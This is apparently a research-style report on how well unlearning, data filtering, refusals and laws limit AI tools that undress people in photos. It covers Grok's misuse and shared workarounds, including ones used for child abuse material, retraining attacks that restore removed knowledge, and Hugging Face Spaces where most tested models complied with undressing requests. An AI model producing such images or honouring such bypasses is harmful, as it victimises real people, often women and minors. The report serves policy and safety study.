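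Training a student from scratch still takes a lot of computation. Their method, UNDO, starts instead from a copy of the unlearned model and mixes random noise into its weights. In an equal mixture, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2 give 0.3. More noise destroys more of the ability that remains hidden in the model, but the developer then needs more training to repair everything else. In the team's tests on languages and arithmetic, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also made unlearning of the WMDP subjects more robust. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps, so they are much weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*.

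Another approach collects the unwanted knowledge in one place during training so that the developer can delete it later. In gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024), examples about a chosen subject can change only a reserved set of weights. Setting those weights to zero should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) on small language models, including one trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the biology knowledge through fine-tuning took about seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. The approach also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because an unlabelled biology article tends to change the weights that already deal with biology. A company could keep the complete model for approved users and give everyone else the version without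 the reserved weights.

Both approaches require decisions before release. Distillation needs a second round of training, and gradient routing needs a list of unwanted subjects before training begins. No published work tests either approach on nudification.

### Filtered pictures

Developers of image models tried filtering training data before most of this research on language models. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on pictures screened by an automatic nudity filter. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. About two weeks later, the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter.

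O'Brien and colleagues could remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones with little effect on general ability, because few texts depend on advanced virology. But people appear in a large share of pictures, so an aggressive nudity filter also removes beach scenes, sports photos and portraits. Losing these harmless pictures makes the finished model worse at drawing anatomy. Developers can reduce the damage with a more accurate filter, but if they keep pictures of swimwear because customers want it, the model still learns most of what a person's body looks like.

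Cretu and colleagues (2025) evaluated a different filter, which removes pictures of children to stop a generator from making child abuse material. They tested it using a harmless substitute for the forbidden pictures. They concluded that existing filters can't find every picture of a child, that filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none, and that it makes a generator worse at legitimate pictures of children. The conclusion about open weights is consistent with the cost estimate from *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering helps much less when the missing material is common and someone can freely retrain the model.

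### Supplying or assembling what is missing

A model can sometimes use knowledge that it never learned, or that was removed, if the user puts it in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning therefore can't control what a model produces. A company would still need filters.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from scientific abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking covered the weaknesses of each in these tests, but every defence failed when the attackers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

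A company that hosts a model could use this weakness by leaving sensitive biology out of the model and attaching a database of it only for users it trusts. The weakness matters less if the missing text is easy to find, since someone who can paste the answer into a prompt already has it.

That last point is less reassuring for pictures, because a person who uploads a photograph to an image editor doesn't yet have the fake they want, and the editor is designed to combine the photograph with other material. Editors that accept several pictures at once can take visual details from them that were never in the training data, so filtering that data doesn't reduce the need to check uploads and finished pictures.

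Models can also develop a withheld ability on their own by combining things they learned from permitted material, as Friedrich and colleagues suspect their image generators did after filtering. More capable models may do this more easily, since Marosi and Antal's most advanced chess models needed very little data to learn a withheld skill. Filtering that greatly weakens an ability in today's image model might weaken it much less in a better model trained on the same filtered pictures.

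### Models already in use

Filtering the training data can't change a model that people are already using, only models trained afterward. If a company announces within days of a scandal that its image editor can no longer undress people, it has almost certainly limited access, added filters, or fine-tuned the existing model, unless a replacement was already nearly finished.

A company that hosts its model can eventually move every user to one trained on filtered pictures and retire the old one, but a developer that releases open weights cannot withdraw the models already in circulation. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using version 1.5.

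## What added friction achieves

Someone who gets a refusal from a hosted service can try another tool or look for a wording that works, just as users could stay with the older version of Stable Diffusion. A block that only obscures an ability reduces harm to the extent that people give up rather than look for a way around it.

### Casual users

The argument for friction is that many abusers are casual. They see other people using AI to undress strangers in photos, copy the request, and have a picture within a minute. If the request fails, many of them will lose interest.

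The evidence on what added friction achieves is indirect. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 requests for abusive edits that people sent to Grok on X during one hour on 7 January 2026. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR argues that X could have blocked those phrases quickly without much effect on other users. It adds that people abused ChatGPT and Google's image editor far less visibly, which suggests that basic safeguards work.

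Both points deserve somewhat less weight. CIR collected the requests by keyword, which favours repetitive ones. ChatGPT also has no public account that posts fakes under strangers' photographs, so any abuse of it would be harder to see. Still, someone who copies a request word for word probably hasn't prepared an alternative.

A study of internet forums supports the same conclusion. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan threads devoted to sexual fakes of real people, written between June and November 2025. In 17,702 of the posts, someone asked others to make a picture. Only 62 of these requests received a reply with a picture or a tool. Many people asked strangers for a fake but apparently didn't want one enough to learn how to make it, even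 though the same threads were full of instructions for doing so at home. The true number of such replies may be higher, because the software that labelled the posts was only moderately accurate at identifying their purpose.

Even if most abusers are casual, they may not make most of the pictures. CIR found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse on X. If 90 people make one fake each and 10 people make 50 each, a block that stops all 90 casual users prevents 90 of the 590 pictures, or about 15%. It could prevent a larger share of the harm if each casual user would have targeted a different classmate, while the heavy users keep targeting the same celebrities.

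### Shared bypasses and other tools

The main objection to relying on friction is that once determined users find a workaround, they share it. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child abuse material with Grok. Clubic reported that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly in June. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes similar tips on Reddit for general-purpose chatbots. A casual user who finds a guide that still works faces little more friction than before the restrictions.

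People can also move to a different tool. To measure this, researchers have to count pictures in two places:

overall reduction = fall on the blocked service − rise everywhere else

Suppose a block cuts the number of fakes on a service from 1,000 a day to 100, but 300 of the missing 900 reappear on other sites. The overall reduction is only 600 a day, because the other 300 were displaced. The company can see the drop of 900 in its own records, but it cannot count the 300 that moved elsewhere.

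Displacement can change the harm even when it doesn't reduce the number of pictures. The @Grok account posted its fakes in public, often in reply to the victim's own photograph. A fake from a private app has no audience until somebody shares it. But a person who moves to downloaded weights has no account to lose and leaves no record with a provider. CIR points out that X subscribers would find it harder to return after a ban because they have given billing information.

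### Grok before and after the restrictions

Several counts of sexualised Grok images predate the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh's figure of about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours in early January. The Decoder reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and extrapolated from this to about 3 million pictures on X. Neither report gives a comparable count from after the restrictions.

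AI Forensics measured the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing in both periods. The share was 53% in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) and later below 10%, but these figures don't account for any change in the total number of images. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

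The two findings together allow a rough estimate. If verified users kept making as many pictures as before, and nobody subscribed in order to continue, there would be 22 pictures after the paywall for every 100 before it. The number showing minimal clothing would fall from 53 to about 2, a drop of roughly 96%. The drop would be smaller if many free users subscribed. Because some of the pictures showed invented people or people who had agreed, these figures aren't a count of victims.

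That estimate covers only the public account. In mid-January, AI Forensics found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content it analysed from Grok's own site and app showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Some of the users who made it may have moved there from X. But xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the previous summer, and without an earlier count we can't tell how much of this material was new.

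Dedicated nudification services were also easy to reach. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026. This total covers weeks before and after the restrictions on Grok, so it can't show whether traffic rose because of them. But people who got a refusal from @Grok had alternatives, some of them reachable directly from X. Nobody has measured how much of the large fall on the public account was an overall fall rather than a move to other services.

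### When a library or a forum closes

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Uploaders had a short time before the models were removed, and users organised to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. This is the clearest documented case of displacement, because the same files reappeared on another site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face that were explicitly designed to make pornographic pictures of female celebrities, which broke the site's own rules.

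The files survived, but fewer people may have used them. Some of Civitai's visitors presumably never found the copies. Medeiros and colleagues looked for an effect on 4chan and saw a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August 2025, which they call "possible displacement". Their data begin on 9 June, after Civitai announced the ban, so they can't compare the rise with the level of mentions before the announcement.

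In May 2026, 4chan closed a board where many users had exchanged fake sexual images. The same month, American platforms began to face penalties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act for ignoring requests to remove such images. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* tracked subsequent activity on the site's technology board. A search for 41 terms about AI image-making found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. Posts increased in late June and spiked in early August.

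Many of those posts were harmless, as Open Measures acknowledges. Results for narrower searches that added sexual terms often rose at the same times, and some users said plainly that they wanted to make fakes of real people. New models released that summer, including FLUX 3 in July, would have increased discussion on a technology board anyway. The study is good evidence that some people went looking for private tools, but it can't show how many of the closed board's users stopped.

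Apple and Google have begun removing apps that advertise undressing, according to Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. Their audit covers ordinary face-swapping apps, which can also put a real person's face on a sexual image. A rule based on advertising leaves these apps in the store, so a user may not have to look outside it.

### Teachers and paid promoters

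Particular people spread bypasses and tools, and friction can apply to those people too. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues identified "educators", who answer questions and share instructions. Among 172 named users who posted fakes, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of these had exchanged posts with an educator before posting any fakes. The researchers infer that educators help turn onlookers into people who make fakes. That is plausible, but they don't report how often onlookers who never made fakes had talked to educators, so 40 out of 71 may not be unusual. Also, more than 95% of the posts were anonymous, and named users may behave differently from anonymous ones.

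Reddit had more advertising. In six forums about sexual AI images, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudification app, and two thirds of these included a referral link, which could earn the poster credit with the app. Only one of the 3,683 mentioned consent. One app dominated the mentions until October 2025, when its owner changed its terms to allow it to end the rewards and cancel credits. Mentions of the app then collapsed, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. The researchers take this as a sign that providers can act to limit the spread of such apps. The drop shows that people stopped promoting the app when doing so no longer earned credits, but sales or use may not have fallen as much.

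Legal risk seems to have changed where some people post without stopping them. Users on 4chan knew about the American law and were mostly unconcerned. Some experienced users said they kept more extreme pictures for encrypted private groups, which they believed the law didn't cover. In the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, one of the researchers says people were still posting such images on 4chan in October 2026. The researchers suggest acting against educators and asking the large public libraries of image models to adopt stricter rules, whose effect would be easy to measure.

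### Hugging Face's image tools

Downloaded weights normally come with some friction, because a person has to install and run them. Hugging Face removes most of it with Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied these pages for AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design*.

On 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each task. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded image. Most of the few checks relied on Stable Diffusion's old safety filter. In a letter to the company, US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan put the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

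Missing checks would matter less if the models themselves couldn't produce nudity, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested that separately. They gave the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces the same short, plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. The other two might still comply on a second attempt, since the test used only one plain request. Nine models chosen by rank can't represent the whole site, but they are the ones a visitor is most likely to find.

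They then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. The Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in a week. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, or about 61% of all requests. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, the target was a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others showed real people.

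Such a high share fits the displacement argument, because almost any service will remove the background from a photograph, but people who want to remove the clothes have to find one that allows it. However, Bouchaud and Semenzin didn't know where the users had come from or what they had tried before. They regard 73% as a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. That isn't certain, since the error message may have led some users to reword and resend a request, and each new version would count.

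Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers adopt safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. In a letter dated 30 July, Hassan asks the company to explain those limits and say how many tools it has removed.

In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) responded with a prototype that tests the Spaces instead of monitoring every request. It runs a Space automatically, then checks whether the output is sexual and whether the face still matches the original picture. They report that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used a common framework that generally allows this testing. Their system found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

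The company may be right that it can't inspect every picture, but it could still run a test like this before it lists or promotes a Space. The prototype, as its developers say, can miss sexual poses in which the person stays clothed, and it can't detect a celebrity fake made without an uploaded photograph. But the Spaces it did find had complied with an automated request, so removing them would at least take away some of the easiest options. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the French government's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator.

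### What laws demand

A law against nudification can forbid a service from ever producing the images, require it to have reasonable safeguards, or ban anyone from offering the tool. Adding friction can satisfy only the second requirement. The table covers rules in force or due to apply by December 2026, except the British row, which describes the position in January.

| Law | Must the output be impossible? | Are reasonable safeguards required? | Is offering the tool forbidden? |
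|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | No | Yes | Yes, if someone designed it for this purpose |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Duties cover tools built into regulated services | No |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | In effect, on its critics' reading | They don't excuse a violation | In effect, if the tool can't avoid the output |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No, but platforms must remove reported images | No |

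The European Parliament approved the EU ban on 16 June 2026 as part of a package of changes to the AI Act. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote in July that the ban would apply from 2 December, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted the package. The ban covers systems designed to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. An app sold for undressing people therefore can't comply by adding a filter, but a general image editor can.

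It is harder to say how much friction counts as "reasonable". Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the Lawfare podcast that what makes a safeguard sufficient would need a lot of attention. A regulator could require a maximum success rate in a fixed test, but the result would depend on the judge, the number of attempts and the choice of requests. It could instead require certain measures, such as checks on every route into the model, but it might then approve measures that don't work.

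Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes the criticism that a ban on apps will miss tools hosted further upstream. The safeguards requirement isn't limited to apps with undressing in their name, so it could reach some of those tools. But one person may have trained the model and another built the Space, while Hugging Face supplies the computers. In a letter, Hassan asks the company who is responsible for what, which a European regulator would also need to know.

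As CIR described it in January 2026, British law mainly punished the person who shared the picture. The sharing offence covers AI-generated images that expose someone's genitals, breasts or buttocks, including through underwear or transparent clothing. CIR also found that the Online Safety Act appeared to apply to an image generator only when it was part of a regulated service such as a social network, so it covered Grok on X but apparently not the same model on Grok's own website. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported in July that the UK had since taken steps to ban nudification apps. Such a ban would target offering the tool rather than sharing the picture.

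Minnesota's governor signed HF 1606 on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. xAI challenged it at the end of July. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to suspend the law, denying a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, largely because the company had waited almost three months to sue. As of 9 September, the court hadn't decided whether the law violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

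### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Minnesota law say it covers too much. In *nudification*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody explain that its definition of "intimate parts" includes the inner thigh and that a picture can break the law even if the person shown agreed to it. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson says Grok would violate the law if she uploaded a photograph of herself in a sundress and it changed the dress to a bikini at her request.

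xAI's court filing adds shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, political parody, and pictures that nobody ever shares. It also complains that the law has no safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for providers that police misuse. Minnesota's older law against sharing intimate images survived a similar challenge because it was much narrower. It required intent and a lack of consent, and it made exceptions for protected speech such as journalism. Masnick's worry is that a higher court will strike down the new law and that people will conclude nudification apps are legal.

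The state has a serious interest, since legislators documented people using these tools to harass others, mostly women. There is also a practical reason for leaving consent out of the law. Someone who shares an ex-partner's picture usually knows whether she agreed, but an image service can't tell that from a photograph and an instruction. If the law punished only non-consensual pictures but made the provider liable for every one, a cautious provider would still refuse to make Tewson's bikini picture.

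Adding consent to the definition would therefore solve only part of the problem. A safe harbour would allow more of the permitted pictures, because a provider with good safeguards could accept some doubtful edits without being liable for every mistake, but some forbidden pictures would also get through. Without a safe harbour, a provider that wants to be certain of complying with the law as its critics read it has to stop people in Minnesota from editing pictures of anyone's body or clothes. It could do that with a regional block, without changing the model's weights.
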